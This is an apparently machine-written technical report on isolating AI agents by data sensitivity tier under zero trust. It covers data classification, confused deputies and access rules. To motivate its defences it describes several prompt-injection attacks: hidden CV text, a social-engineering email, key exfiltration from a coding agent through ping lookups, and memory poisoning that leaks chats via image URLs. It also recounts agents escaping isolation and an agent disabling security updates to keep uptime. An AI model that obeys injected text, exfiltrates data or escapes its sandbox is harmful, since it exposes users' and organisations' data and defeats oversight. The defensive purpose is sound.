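# Sandboxing AI Agents by Data Sensitivity Tier within a Zero-Trust Architecture

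## Agents, sandboxes, sensitivity tiers and zero trust

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, with limited human direction. Organisations use agents to answer customers, write software and handle correspondence, which requires access to the organisation's data. An agent can leak whatever it can read and damage whatever it can change. One proposal for limiting this harm is to separate agents by the sensitivity of the data they handle, so that an agent that reads public web pages and one that reads payroll records run in different environments with different permissions. The organisation enforces this separation with components of its zero-trust architecture, a security design that decides each access request on identity, context and policy, and never grants access on network location alone.

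Sandboxing by data sensitivity and zero trust both predate today's AI agents. Agents make them harder to apply because a language model cannot reliably distinguish instructions from text it is only supposed to read.

### How an agent works

A language model only takes in text and predicts what text should come next. Ordinary software around it turns some of its output into action. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes this arrangement as a model calling tools in a loop. In its example, a user asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent email, summarise what happened and save the summary to a file. The software puts this request and descriptions of the available tools into the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before writing. The model writes a call to the email search tool, and the software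 runs the search and adds the results to the context. The model then reads the longer context and writes its next call. This repeats until the model writes a final answer instead of a call.

Many agents also have a memory, which consists of notes that the software saves in one session and loads into the context of a later one. The tools need credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that prove to a mail server or a database that a request comes from an account with permission. The agent can use a credential without the model ever seeing it. If the software holds a key to the customer database, anyone whose text leads the model to write a database query is in effect using that key. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which six security agencies from five countries wrote together in 2026, warns that users' prompts, internal documents and keys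 accumulate in one system, making it an attractive target.

### Prompt injection

A model receives everything in its context as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments in which it processes text. The user's request and a stranger's email arrive in the same form, with nothing in that form to show which has the authority to give instructions. This allows prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in content that an agent is likely to read, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its user. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs. A candidate adds invisible text telling the model to approve the CV for interview, and the model treats that text as an instruction, although the recruiter supplied the CV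 as data.

The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep the command separate from the user's input so that the database engine never interprets the input as a command. David C thinks the comparison is dangerous because a language model has no such separation to enforce. Developers can train the model to prioritise its instructions, mark off outside text with tags, or screen incoming text for attacks. These measures make a successful attack less likely, but they don't create a boundary between instructions and outside text.

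Screening is less effective than it sounds. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, which manipulates people with plausible lies. One email was written as a routine follow-up about restructuring materials and said that the reader's AI assistant was authorised to look up an employee's details and submit them to an outside address. The attack worked in half of the tests that used one particular user request. To catch it, a filter would have to detect a lie, often without the context that exposes it.

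A useful agent must follow some of the instructions it comes across. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarise an entry in a software team's issue tracker. If the entry depends on another, the agent may sensibly summarise both. Tool documentation, too, is useful only because it changes what the agent does. These cases differ from an attack in who wrote the text and how far it shifts the task, but an agent often has no reliable record of the author.

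*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the best public measurement, from a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack AI agents. The agents ran on 13 models, across 41 scenarios of tool use, coding and computer operation. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and left it out of its final reply to the user. The contestants succeeded 8,648 times, with success rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

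Contestants could see the conversation so far and knew exactly which action they had to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn and make no claim about how often attacks succeed in real-world use. But successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout the contest, so at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who can try two hundred times should expect about one success. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. The organiser, Gray Swan, reran the competition as recently as August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

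A guard that refuses 99% of forbidden requests still lets through 1%, which attackers can search for, as Christodorescu and colleagues point out. Nobody can prove that a language model will always apply a policy correctly, and OpenAI has called prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by security researchers at Google, several universities and other companies, concludes that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs, and enforce the rules outside it.

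### Compromised agents, misbehaving agents and confused deputies

A compromised agent is one that an attacker steers through prompt injection, stolen credentials or a corrupted component. A misbehaving agent does harm or exceeds its task with no attacker involved. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent that is told to maximise a system's uptime and disables security updates because they cause reboots.

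Suppose a company's agent answers suppliers' questions about invoices, and its account can also open the payroll folder. One supplier hides a line in an invoice that tells the agent to attach the payroll file to its reply. On another day, an honest supplier asks why a payment is late, and the agent concludes that the finance team was short of staff and attaches the same file as evidence. The agent is compromised in the first case and misbehaving in the second. Removing the account's access to the payroll folder would prevent both leaks.

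*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* sets the same requirements whether a forbidden action results from manipulation, model error or misaligned objectives. The sandbox boundary must still hold when the agent itself tries to get past it. The paper cites an incident in which OpenAI's agents, running in internal evaluations with reduced safeguards, escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure and broke into systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

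The dishonest supplier had no permission to access the payroll file, so it used the agent's permission instead. Security engineers call a privileged program that is tricked in this way a confused deputy. The term comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a compiler (a program that translates source code) at a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite the billing data.

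Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own licence and the user's, which it could not keep apart. He proposed capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and authorise the holder to use it, so that a program must specify which authority it is using for each action. An agent also acts on authority from several sources, but its model processes all their requests as one text. David C therefore calls language models inherently confusable deputies. He argues that engineers can reduce the likelihood and impact of the flaw in these models but cannot repair it as they can in the classical case. He advises designers to assume that an attacker may gain use of every tool the model can call.

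Under that assumption, the size of the problem is the agent's blast radius, meaning everything it could disclose, alter or destroy if it were compromised or misbehaved. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts for convenience. An attacker takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow and inherits all of that access, then changes contracts and approves payments while the audit logs show a trusted agent at work. Although the tool was low-risk, the damage depended on the agent's permissions. OpenAI makes a similar point by comparing agents to customer support staff. A company expects some customers to deceive its staff, so it uses software to cap the refunds a customer can receive.

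### Two meanings of sandboxing

A sandbox is an environment that limits what an agent's code can run, read, write and reach over the network. People use the word for two separate measures. The first isolates the place where code runs. A virtual machine or a container gives the agent its own file system and processes, so a destructive command damages the sandbox but not the host computer. The second restricts which data and tools the agent may use. For example, it might let the agent read only one mailbox and not send any email.

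An agent that is isolated but not restricted can still leak data it is authorized to hold. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, in which a prompt hidden in a code file told the agent to read secret keys from a settings file and then run ping, a command that checks whether another computer responds. Ping first has to look up the other computer's address by name. The agent put the keys into that name, so the lookup sent them to the attacker's server. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many network commands, but its developers had allowed ping without it. The agent did not have to escape any isolation, so a container with the same settings file and the same lookups allowed would have leaked the same keys.

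In another case in the paper, which needed no command, injected text planted an instruction in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac application. The application then sent the user's conversations to an attacker by loading an invisible image whose web address contained their text. Routes like these are forms of egress, meaning any way that data leaves an agent's environment, including messages, web requests and the arguments that an agent passes to its tools. OpenAI analyses such attacks as a combination of a source, which is a way to influence the agent, and a sink, which is an action that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party. The attacker needs both, so blocking either one stops the attack.

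*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states that restricting access controls only whether an agent gets information, not how the agent uses it afterwards. A scheme that separates agents by data must therefore also control their egress.

### Four sensitivity tiers

A sensitivity tier is a class of data ranked by the harm its disclosure would cause. Organisations differ in how many tiers they use and what they call them, but four are enough for this report.

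| Tier | Harm from disclosure | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| Public | None | Press releases, published prices |
| Internal | Minor | Staff handbook, routine meeting notes |
| Confidential | Serious, to the organisation or to people it deals with | Contracts, customer records, payroll |
| Restricted | Severe or lasting | Medical files, merger plans, master encryption keys |

Restricting an agent to lower sensitivity tiers limits its blast radius. If an agent can reach nothing above the internal tier, an attacker who fully controls it cannot make it disclose a medical file, provided the boundary holds. The Australian Signals Directorate would go further and keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Tiers rank content only by secrecy, not by whether it is safe to read. A public web page sits in the lowest tier, yet it is an obvious place to hide an injection. Some security frameworks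 also use "tier" in a different sense, to mean a maturity tier, which is a stage in an organisation's adoption of security controls.

### Zero trust

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the standard account of zero trust. It sets out the principles and components for civilian government systems, and other organisations may use it too. Zero trust replaced perimeter security, in which an organisation put firewalls between its network and the internet, checked people as they came in, and gave those inside access to a broad collection of resources. Intruders who got past the perimeter could then move easily from machine to machine, which security engineers call lateral movement. Remote work and cloud services weakened this approach further because organisations no longer had a single perimeter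 to defend.

The idea came together over some years. The US Department of Defense and its information systems agency published a strategy called "black core", which moved attention from the perimeter to the security of individual transactions. In 2004 the Jericho Forum publicised "de-perimeterisation", the argument against trusting anything because of where it sits on a network. John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester. Rose and colleagues give seven tenets, which they call an ideal goal, and they accept that a given organisation may not put every one into practice in its purest form:

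1. The organisation treats every data source and computing service as a resource.
2. It secures all communication, whichever network the communication comes from.
3. It grants access to individual resources per session, with the least privilege that the task needs, and access to one resource brings no automatic access to another.
4. It decides access by a dynamic policy that takes in the requester's identity, the state of the requesting device or software and, where useful, behaviour and circumstances.
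5. It monitors the security of all its devices and software and trusts none of them inherently.
6. It authenticates and authorises strictly before it allows access, and keeps re-evaluating afterwards.
7. It collects as much information as it can about devices, traffic and requests, and uses it to improve security.

In a zero-trust architecture, a policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point in the request's path opens or closes the connection. Rose and colleagues compare the pair to airport security, where passengers go through a checkpoint and then move about a departure area in which everyone is trusted. The checkpoint can't control what happens beyond it, so the trusted area should be as small as possible. For the same reason, microsegmentation divides a network into small zones and checks the traffic between them against policy.

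Under the fourth tenet of this design, policies can already vary with the sensitivity of the resource, and Rose and colleagues list sensitivity among the requirements that a resource's custodians and the people responsible for the business process should set together. They also describe sandboxing, in which approved applications run in compartments that protect them from a possibly infected computer, whereas an agent's sandbox mainly protects everything else from the agent.

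The design has a gap where agents are concerned. Rose and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with the credentials and computer of a human resources employee may still be able to open the employee database, because the account is authorized to do so. Monitoring may detect an unusual pattern of access. A hijacked agent is harder to detect than an attacker with stolen credentials, because the agent uses its own credentials and the request comes from the software that normally makes it. Rose and colleagues anticipated this kind of attack, warning that an attacker who can interact with a software agent that manages network security might induce it to perform a task the attacker isn't authorized to do. A policy decision point can refuse a hijacked agent a file above its tier. But once a file within its tier has passed the enforcement point and entered the model's context, the check on that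 request is over, and only a control on egress can keep the contents from leaving.

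## Classifying the data and mapping what each agent can reach

A policy decision point can deny an agent a file above the agent's tier only if it can look up the file's tier, so an organisation must classify its data before it can separate agents by sensitivity. It must also find out what each agent can already reach, which may be more than anyone intended. The organisation first chooses the tiers, then gives each store of data an owner, and then labels the contents. After that, it traces what each agent can read, what enters the model's context and where the results can go.

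A hypothetical insurer holds 400,000 internal documents (including years of helpdesk tickets), 1,000,000 confidential customer records and 20,000 restricted medical files. Its staff use one AI assistant, which can read all of them, to answer questions about claims and email customers. The assistant's model runs on an outside provider's computers.

### Choosing the tiers

US federal agencies rate most of their unclassified information under NIST's *Standards for Security Categorization of Federal Information and Information Systems* (2004). They give each type of information three scores, for confidentiality (preventing unauthorised disclosure), integrity (preventing improper change or destruction) and availability (keeping access timely and reliable). Each score is low if a failure would have a limited adverse effect, moderate if the effect would be serious, and high if it would be severe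 or catastrophic. In NIST's examples, a law enforcement agency's investigative files score high for confidentiality and moderate for the other two. Information on a public web server gets "not applicable" for confidentiality and moderate for integrity and availability.

The four sensitivity tiers correspond only to the confidentiality score, so they don't measure the damage an agent could do by editing data. As the web server example shows, a stranger can read a "public" price list without harming anyone, but a false price could cost the company money. The insurer should also record an integrity score for any store that an agent can write to.

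When a system holds several types of information, NIST applies a high-water mark, which gives the system the highest score among those types for each objective.

$$\text{impact}(\text{system}, \text{objective}) = \max_{\text{types } t \text{ in the system}} \text{impact}(t, \text{objective})$$

A purchasing system with sensitive contract information (moderate, moderate, low) and routine paperwork (low, low, low) therefore scores moderate, moderate, low. Managers can raise a score above the formula's result. In another of NIST's examples, a power plant's control system scores low for confidentiality, but its managers raise that score to moderate because disclosure of the system's workings would do more harm than disclosure of the data.

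The UK government classifies information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET. Under the Cabinet Office's *Government Security Classifications Policy* (2024), the tier reflects both the harm from disclosure and the attackers an organisation should expect. SECRET information needs secure networks on dedicated physical infrastructure that can withstand highly capable and determined attackers. Most public-sector information is OFFICIAL, the lowest tier, and the companion guidance, *Considerations for Security Advisors* (2024), compares the threats at that tier to those facing a large private company. Almost everything the insurer holds would therefore be OFFICIAL. Officials make finer distinctions within the tier with extra markings, such as -SENSITIVE for information whose disclosure is likely to do moderate damage.

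Companies often use the four names adopted here, or close variants. Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2026), in *Data Classification Practices*, a NIST demonstration of commercial labelling tools, give "Restricted, Confidential, and Public or Internal" as typical sensitivity levels. The three schemes line up only roughly:

| Corporate tier | US federal confidentiality score | Nearest UK government marking |
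|---|---|---|
| Public | Not applicable | OFFICIAL, for public release |
| Internal | Low | OFFICIAL |
| Confidential | Moderate | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE |
| Restricted | High | OFFICIAL-SENSITIVE, recipients only; SECRET or above in extreme cases |

In *Data Classification Concepts and Considerations for Improving Data Protection*, Newhouse, Souppaya and colleagues (2023) have each organisation define its own types of data, such as vendor invoices or protected health information, rather than use a fixed set of levels. The organisation links each type to a set of protection requirements. One document can carry several labels, and the organisation must then meet the requirements of all of them. Comments on this draft closed in January 2024 and comments on the 2026 draft closed on 30 March 2026, but NIST lists no final version of either. NIST originally planned to recommend rules for handling data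 as well, but the 2026 draft covers only finding, identifying and labelling it.

Finer data categories allow more specific rules. As Newhouse and colleagues point out, the label "sensitive data" doesn't specify which protections apply, whereas "protected health information" lets an organisation withhold certain records from certain business partners. However, finer categories also make new or changed data harder and more expensive to classify. The UK government replaced six levels with three in 2014, a change that *Radical overhaul for Whitehall security* presented as a way to speed up work and save money. *Whitehall starts using simpler security classifications* added that staff would classify information more consistently. The extra markings inside OFFICIAL suggest that finer distinctions were still needed.

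For agents, each extra tier also means another environment to build and more boundaries to enforce. Four tiers give six pairs in which data could pass from a higher tier to a lower one, and six tiers give fifteen. The insurer can avoid most of this extra work by keeping four tiers and adding a second label for the type of data. A rule based on that label can then keep a payroll agent away from medical files without a fifth tier.

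### Giving the data owners

The security team often can't tell which tier a document belongs in. Newhouse and colleagues divide the work of classifying and protecting data among three groups. The business owner understands what the data is for and has the main say in its classification. Compliance staff know which laws and regulations apply. The technology owners run the systems that hold the data and enforce the protections. At the insurer, the head of claims would own the medical files, and the IT department would control access to them without deciding how sensitive they are.

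The owners should write down what each tier means separately from how to protect it, because what counts as a medical record changes slowly, while storage systems and security controls change often. The owners should also number each version of the classification policy so that staff and software can spot labels from an outdated version.

Data needs a label as soon as somebody creates, finds or imports it, because evidence about its origin is easiest to collect then. Newhouse and colleagues advise reclassifying imported data even if the sender has labelled it, since the sender may have mislabelled it or may follow different rules. They suggest keeping the sender's label alongside the new one, with a prefix to show where it came from.

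### Labelling by hand, by rule and by machine

A label is metadata attached to a document or recorded in a catalogue. In a database with fixed fields, the designers can label each field once, because a field for first names should never contain a diagnosis. Documents, emails, images and recordings have no such structure. Newhouse and colleagues cite research estimating that 80–90% of organisational data is unstructured, and most of the labelling effort goes into this data.

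People can label documents by hand. In one part of the 2026 demonstration, the sender of an email chose its level from a drop-down list, and a labelled attachment set the lowest level the sender could choose. Manual labelling uses the author's knowledge, but it depends on each person's accuracy and is hard to do consistently at scale.

Software can also apply rules. A simple rule counts keywords, while a more precise one searches for patterns, such as the format of a card number or a patient identifier. Other rules use a file's location, author or name. Location works well where the organisation controls what people store in each place. Newhouse and colleagues reject it as a basis for labelling files in a shared folder that anyone can write to, because the folder's location is a poor guide to its contents.

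Classification rules need careful thresholds. For the 2026 demonstration, Newhouse and colleagues ran several commercial tools on identical copies of 25,884 synthetic files with fictitious patient details. One tool labelled 10,363 files "Health Information High". Another tool based its levels on the number of instances it found in each document, and labelled files containing health records "Health Info Low". That count can measure how many people a leak would affect, but it understates the harm to a single patient whose entire history is in one file. The insurer should put any file with at least one identifiable diagnosis in the restricted tier.

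In machine labelling, people classify a set of examples and train a model to label the rest. Newhouse and colleagues consider this the most capable automatic method, but it is complex to run and needs examples that cover every category. If the labeller is a language model, it is also vulnerable to prompt injection, where a line hidden in a document could cause it to assign the public tier. Its output should therefore never lower a label without a separate check.

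The best available error rates are for labels that people applied. For *Managing Sensitive Information* (2006), US congressional auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed 111 classified documents from five offices of the Secretary of Defense. They questioned the classification decision for 29 documents (26%) and found at least one marking error in 92 (83%). The sample wasn't random, so these rates don't describe the whole Department of Defense. The department's inspector general later reported discrepancies in 70% of the documents reviewed and errors in every email. *DoD Inspector General Report on Overclassification Misses the Mark*, a commentary from the Federation of American Scientists, criticizes the inspector general's review for dealing mostly with procedural faults rather than whether the information needed protecting.

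Procedural faults matter more when software reads the labels. A person can usually guess what a misspelt marking means, but a policy decision point that searches for an exact label will find none, and its default setting will then determine whether the agent can open the file. The insurer should set the default to deny agents access to any file without a valid label.

The 2026 demonstration could have produced error rates for automatic labelling, because the team had created the files and knew their contents. But Newhouse and colleagues left error checking out of the project's scope. An organisation therefore has to measure its own tools' error rates, and random checks can miss many sensitive documents. Suppose the insurer's staff read 300 internal documents chosen at random and find no medical information. By a standard approximation, the upper limit of the true rate at 95% confidence is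 3 divided by the sample size, or 1%, so as many as 4,000 of the 400,000 documents could still contain medical information. To lower that limit to 40 documents, the staff would have to read 30,000 and find no medical information in any of them. They would learn more by checking where medical details are likely to turn up, such as tickets from the claims department.

### Why a missed label is worse than an excessive one

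Suppose a tool labels the insurer's staff handbook restricted. When an employee asks an agent about annual leave, the agent cannot open the handbook, the employee complains, and someone corrects the label. If the tool instead labels a medical report internal, every agent cleared for internal data can read the report and send it wherever internal data may go. Nothing stops working, so nobody has a reason to look for the mistake, and correcting the label later won't recover a report that an agent has already sent out.

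The rule for doubtful cases follows from the two costs. Let $p$ be the probability that a document is restricted, $M$ the cost of labelling a restricted document too low and $E$ the cost of labelling an ordinary one too high. The higher label is the better choice when

$$pM > (1-p)E, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > \frac{E}{M+E}.$$

If labeling a restricted document too low does 99 times as much harm as labeling an unrestricted one too high, a 1% chance that a document is restricted justifies the higher label. A tool that picks the most likely label would put that document in the lower tier.

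If labels are too high, agents may refuse so many ordinary requests that staff ask for blanket exceptions or paste documents into an unapproved chatbot, where no tier's controls apply. The insurer should therefore count labels that are too high separately from those that are too low, and make it easy to report a label that is too high.

Labels also need protection from the agents they restrict. In the 2026 demonstration, one product stored its labels in the editable properties of office documents, and another read those labels and could reclassify the files. An agent with the same permissions could lower a file's tier and then read or send it. The policy decision point should use a catalogue that agents cannot change, or labels cryptographically bound to their documents so that tampering can be detected.

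### Mixed stores

Many stores hold data from several tiers. Kelly Herrell, interviewed in Help Net Security's *What to do first when you get 90 days to secure AI*, says the ticketing system surprises people most. One ticket can contain a pasted log with a working credential, a customer's account details and a full description of how an incident happened. Herrell is the chief executive of Nol8, which sells software for controlling data as it moves to and from agents, but the example will be familiar to most people who have worked with a helpdesk.

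A few such tickets would make the insurer's whole ticketing system restricted under the high-water mark. That is safe, but it shuts lower-tier agents out of thousands of harmless tickets about printers. Labelling each ticket separately is more precise. Labelling parts of a ticket is more precise still, but Newhouse and colleagues list doing so among the difficulties of current labelling technology.

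Another option is to give the agent a filtered copy. Sathiesh Veera, an AI architect at AT&T interviewed on Software Engineering Radio, recommends a separate data source for each business purpose, with sensitive details removed or masked before the agent can search it. This can be a database view that leaves out the card number column, or a document search index that contains only the material one task needs. Herrell prefers to remove sensitive fields in transit, because every new role and agent adds more masked copies.

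Staff can inspect a filtered copy before any agent uses it, but the copy goes out of date and adds to the data they must protect. A filter in transit works on current data but has to catch every secret as it passes. Herrell wants such filters to be deterministic, so that the same input always produces the same decision. That makes them easier to test, but a deterministic filter that misses one password format will miss it every time. For the insurer's tickets, the filtered copy is the better choice. It would be an index of reviewed solutions to common problems, with the raw tickets kept in the restricted tier.

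### Harmless records that become sensitive together

Suppose an internal rota at the insurer shows which caseworkers handle cancer claims, and confidential customer records name each customer's caseworker. Neither source contains a diagnosis, but an agent that reads both can list customers who probably have cancer. That list belongs in the restricted tier, even though the higher of the two original labels is only confidential. The highest label among the inputs is therefore only a minimum for the combined result.

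*Considerations for Security Advisors* distinguishes aggregation by volume, where many records of one kind accumulate, from aggregation by association, where links between records reveal something new. Under this guidance, the original records usually keep their classification, but a new dataset that links them may need a higher one. The insurer can therefore leave the rota in the internal tier and restrict the combined dataset.

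Before agents, a person had to know where to look, query two systems and connect the answers. Herrell argues that this effort worked as an unofficial security control, and that agents remove it. The insurer's data owners can list the combinations they know to be dangerous and block an agent's access to one half of each. Here, they could block the rota, which the assistant does not need. But nobody can list every revealing combination in 1.4 million items, so labels on individual records will always miss some. Limiting how many stores one agent can search reduces the combinations it can make, including those nobody thought of.

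### Embeddings, memory, caches and logs

Agents also create new copies of the data they use. To make documents searchable by meaning, software splits them into passages and converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. The agent's software compares a question with these embeddings and retrieves the closest passages. Those passages then go to the model, as Veera describes. A search index built on the insurer's medical files therefore returns medical text. Even without the text, the embeddings encode some of its meaning, so they should stay in the same tier as the files unless someone can show that an attacker could learn nothing useful from the embeddings.

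An agent's memory may contain a summary of a medical file that the agent read last month, and a cache may hold the whole file. Logs can record prompts, tool results and replies, often in a monitoring system that many engineers can open. Each of these copies should take at least the highest tier of the data that went into it. The catalogue should also record each copy's sources, so that the system can relabel or delete the copies when an owner raises a document's tier or deletes the document. Labelling a running session is a separate problem, because the label must change as the agent reads.

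### Credentials

The insurer should put all credentials, including passwords and keys, in the restricted tier because of what they give access to. NIST requires agencies to protect password files and key-management information at the level of the most sensitive user data in the system. Read literally, this would allow a low tier for the password to a system with only low-tier data. The insurer should be stricter because people reuse passwords and an account's permissions can grow after someone has labelled its key.

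If someone pastes a credential into a ticket, staff should cancel it, issue a new one and then remove the old one from the ticket. Labeling it is not enough, because an unknown number of people or agents may already have read it. Even an agent cleared for restricted data rarely needs a credential in its context, because the software around the model logs in for it.

### Tracing each agent's data paths

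Once the stores have labels, the insurer can map each agent against them. Herrell says that he never asks for a list of agents first. He asks instead about the stores within each agent's reach, the data that gets into its context, the tools, models and other agents it can contact, and the places its results end up. In his view, an inventory of agents shows what an organisation believes it deployed, and the data paths show what it exposed. The tracing can go in five steps:

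1. List every credential the agent's software holds and every store each credential opens. Design documents describe only what the agent is supposed to read, which may be much less than its permissions allow.
2. Record the highest tier in each store, and whether outsiders can add text to it. A store of customer letters may be confidential and still contain injected instructions.
3. Check what each tool returns to the context. In an example from Software Engineering Radio, a customer asks about the date and amount of a last payment, and the model requests every column of the payments table.
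4. List every destination, including replies, emails, web requests, other agents, memory and logs. Include the model provider if the model runs elsewhere, because everything in the context goes there. Veera notes that a contract can restrict what the provider does with the data but cannot prevent prompt injection.
5. Test the map. Staff should log in with the agent's own account, try to open stores that it should not reach, and compare the results with records of what the agent has actually read.

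For the insurer's assistant, the map might begin like this:

| Store | Items | Tier | Owner | What enters the context | Can outsiders add text? |
|---|---:|---|---|---|---|
| Staff documents and tickets | 400,000 | Internal, with some mislabelled tickets | Head of operations | Passages that match a search | Yes, through pasted customer emails |
| Customer records | 1,000,000 | Confidential | Head of customer service | The whole record | Yes, through customers' messages |
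| Medical files | 20,000 | Restricted | Head of claims | The whole file | Yes, through reports from clinics |

Data from all three stores can reach staff screens, customers' inboxes, the assistant's memory and logs, and the model provider. A customer could therefore send a message with hidden instructions that make the assistant reply with someone else's medical file. The medical files make up 1.4% of the items, but under the high-water mark they put the whole assistant in the restricted tier.

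### Whether to classify everything first

An organisation with agents already running has to decide how much of this work to finish before it restricts them. Given 90 days and a modest budget, Herrell would spend the first week mapping data paths and measuring what sensitive data crosses them. He would then enforce policy on the riskiest paths and postpone classifying every piece of data perfectly. His company sells enforcement in the data path, so his advice favours its product. He also gives no figures for his claim that almost no organisation can state what an agent should see in a given interaction. Microsoft's *New tools and guidance* (2026) calls data classification and labelling "essential controls" in zero trust for AI. Microsoft has a commercial interest too, since it sells labelling software.

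Herrell is right about the order, because an agent that can email medical files today is dangerous however carefully the company labels its meeting notes. Newhouse and colleagues also found it useful to try a classification scheme on a small set of files first, to avoid repeated runs over the whole collection. But controlling the riskiest paths requires some idea of which data is sensitive. Herrell's preferred enforcement point checks each message's contents instead of its label, so it also has to classify data as the data moves, with the same risk of missing something.

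A rough classification of whole data stores is enough to start. The insurer already knows which system holds its medical files, so it can label all 20,000 as restricted without reading them. It can then withdraw the assistant's access to that system until a separate agent is ready to take over the medical work. Next, staff can block the assistant's access to raw tickets while they search them for credentials and medical details. The customer records already have fixed fields, so their owner can decide which ones the assistant needs. Staff can label the remaining internal documents over the following months, since these are numerous and mostly low-risk.

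## Deciding which tier each agent may enter

Once the insurer has labelled its main data stores, it can decide how much of the assistant's access to keep. The assistant works for different people on different tasks, so one fixed clearance would be too crude. A claims manager may read medical files, but that doesn't mean every agent she uses should.

### The minimum rule

The tiers run from 0 (public) to 3 (restricted). An agent may read a document only if the document's tier is no higher than any of three limits: the user's clearance, the limit for the task, and the agent ceiling, which is the highest tier the agent may read, whoever is using it.

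$$\text{tier}(d) \le \min\big(\text{clearance}(u),\ \text{ceiling}(a),\ \text{limit}(k)\big)$$

Here $d$ is the document, $u$ the user, $a$ the agent and $k$ the task. If the rule left out the user's clearance, a trainee could ask the agent for a file he can't open himself, making the agent a confused deputy. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The agent ceiling matters most when the user is senior. If a director asks an agent to read a supplier's website and the page contains a prompt injection, the attacker gains the director's access unless the agent's ceiling is lower than the director's clearance. The task limit stops a small job from opening everything that the director and the agent could both reach.

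Task limits are the hardest of these to set. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) define privilege escalation as any action outside the smallest set that the user's request requires. They have to assume that an "oracle" supplies this set, because often nobody knows it in advance. The insurer can approximate it with a short list of task types, each with its own limit. For example, an agent explaining the leave policy could go no higher than the internal tier, and one answering a billing question no higher than the confidential tier. Ordinary software should pick the task type before the model reads any outside text, because an instruction injected into that text could otherwise lead the model to pick a type with a higher limit.

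Some agents run without a user. In *Zero risk isn't the job*, Clinton (2026), Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, separates agents that have their own single-purpose account from agents that use the credentials of a person at a keyboard. He finds accountability least clear in between, where an agent uses someone's identity in systems that the person isn't watching. If an agent has its own account, the insurer can set a clearance for that account and apply that clearance instead of the user's. When a customer writes to an agent, the customer is the user, and her clearance covers only published information and her own record.

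The policy decision point should apply the rule to every request. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a support agent that relied on approvals stored since start-up. An attacker who took over its scheduling component could use account-management functions that should have required a new check.

### Need-to-know compartments

Payroll files and claims records are both confidential, but an agent that handles claims has no use for payroll. The insurer's labels for types of data can separate them by serving as compartments, and a reader must hold every compartment marked on a document to open it. The user, the agent and the task each have a set of compartments, and the agent can use only those that appear in all three sets:

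$$K(d) \subseteq K(u) \cap K(a) \cap K(k)$$

Suppose a claims handler asks the insurer's customer service agent to draft a progress report for a customer.

| | Tier | Compartments |
|---|---|---|
| Claims handler | Restricted (3) | Claims, medical |
| Customer service agent | Confidential (2) | Claims, billing |
| Task: report a claim's progress | Confidential (2) | Claims |
| Combined limit | Confidential (2) | Claims |

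The agent requests the customer's claim record, which is confidential (tier 2) and marked "claims". The policy decision point allows the request because the combined limit is 2 and the combined set includes "claims", the only compartment the record requires.

The agent then requests a doctor's report, which is restricted and marked "claims" and "medical". The policy decision point denies the request because the report's tier, 3, is higher than the permitted tier, 2, and the combined set doesn't include "medical". The handler can still open the report herself in the claims system. This may annoy her, but the agent also reads customers' emails, any of which could carry a prompt injection.

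### No reading up, no writing down

The minimum rule controls only reading, so data can leak even when every agent stays within its read limit. Suppose the customer service agent can also edit the staff wiki, which is internal. An attacker uses an injected email to make it paste customers' bank details into a wiki page. A second agent, whose ceiling is internal, later reads the page and repeats the details to an employee with no clearance for customer records.

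Military computers raised the same problem in the 1970s. The US Air Force wanted people with different clearances to share one machine, but a program run by a cleared user might contain hidden code that copied secrets into a file anyone could open. In reports that began in 1973, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the research organisation MITRE proposed two rules. A program may not read data above its own level (no read up), and it may not write to anything below its own level (no write down). Together they give

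$$\text{tier}(\text{source}) \le \text{tier}(\text{agent}) \le \text{tier}(\text{destination}).$$

The same inequality holds at each further step, so data can't reach a lower tier through any chain of agents and files. The wiki edit fails because the agent's tier is 2 and the wiki's is 1. The agent's tier in this formula can be its ceiling or the highest tier it has read so far this session. Using the highest tier read blocks less ordinary work, but software must update the agent's label as it reads.

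A message to another agent counts as a write. Ji and colleagues describe an older attack on phones in which an app that can read email credentials passes them to one that can use the internet, so the two together can steal credentials that neither could steal alone. Two agents with separate permissions can do the same unless the rule covers the messages between them.

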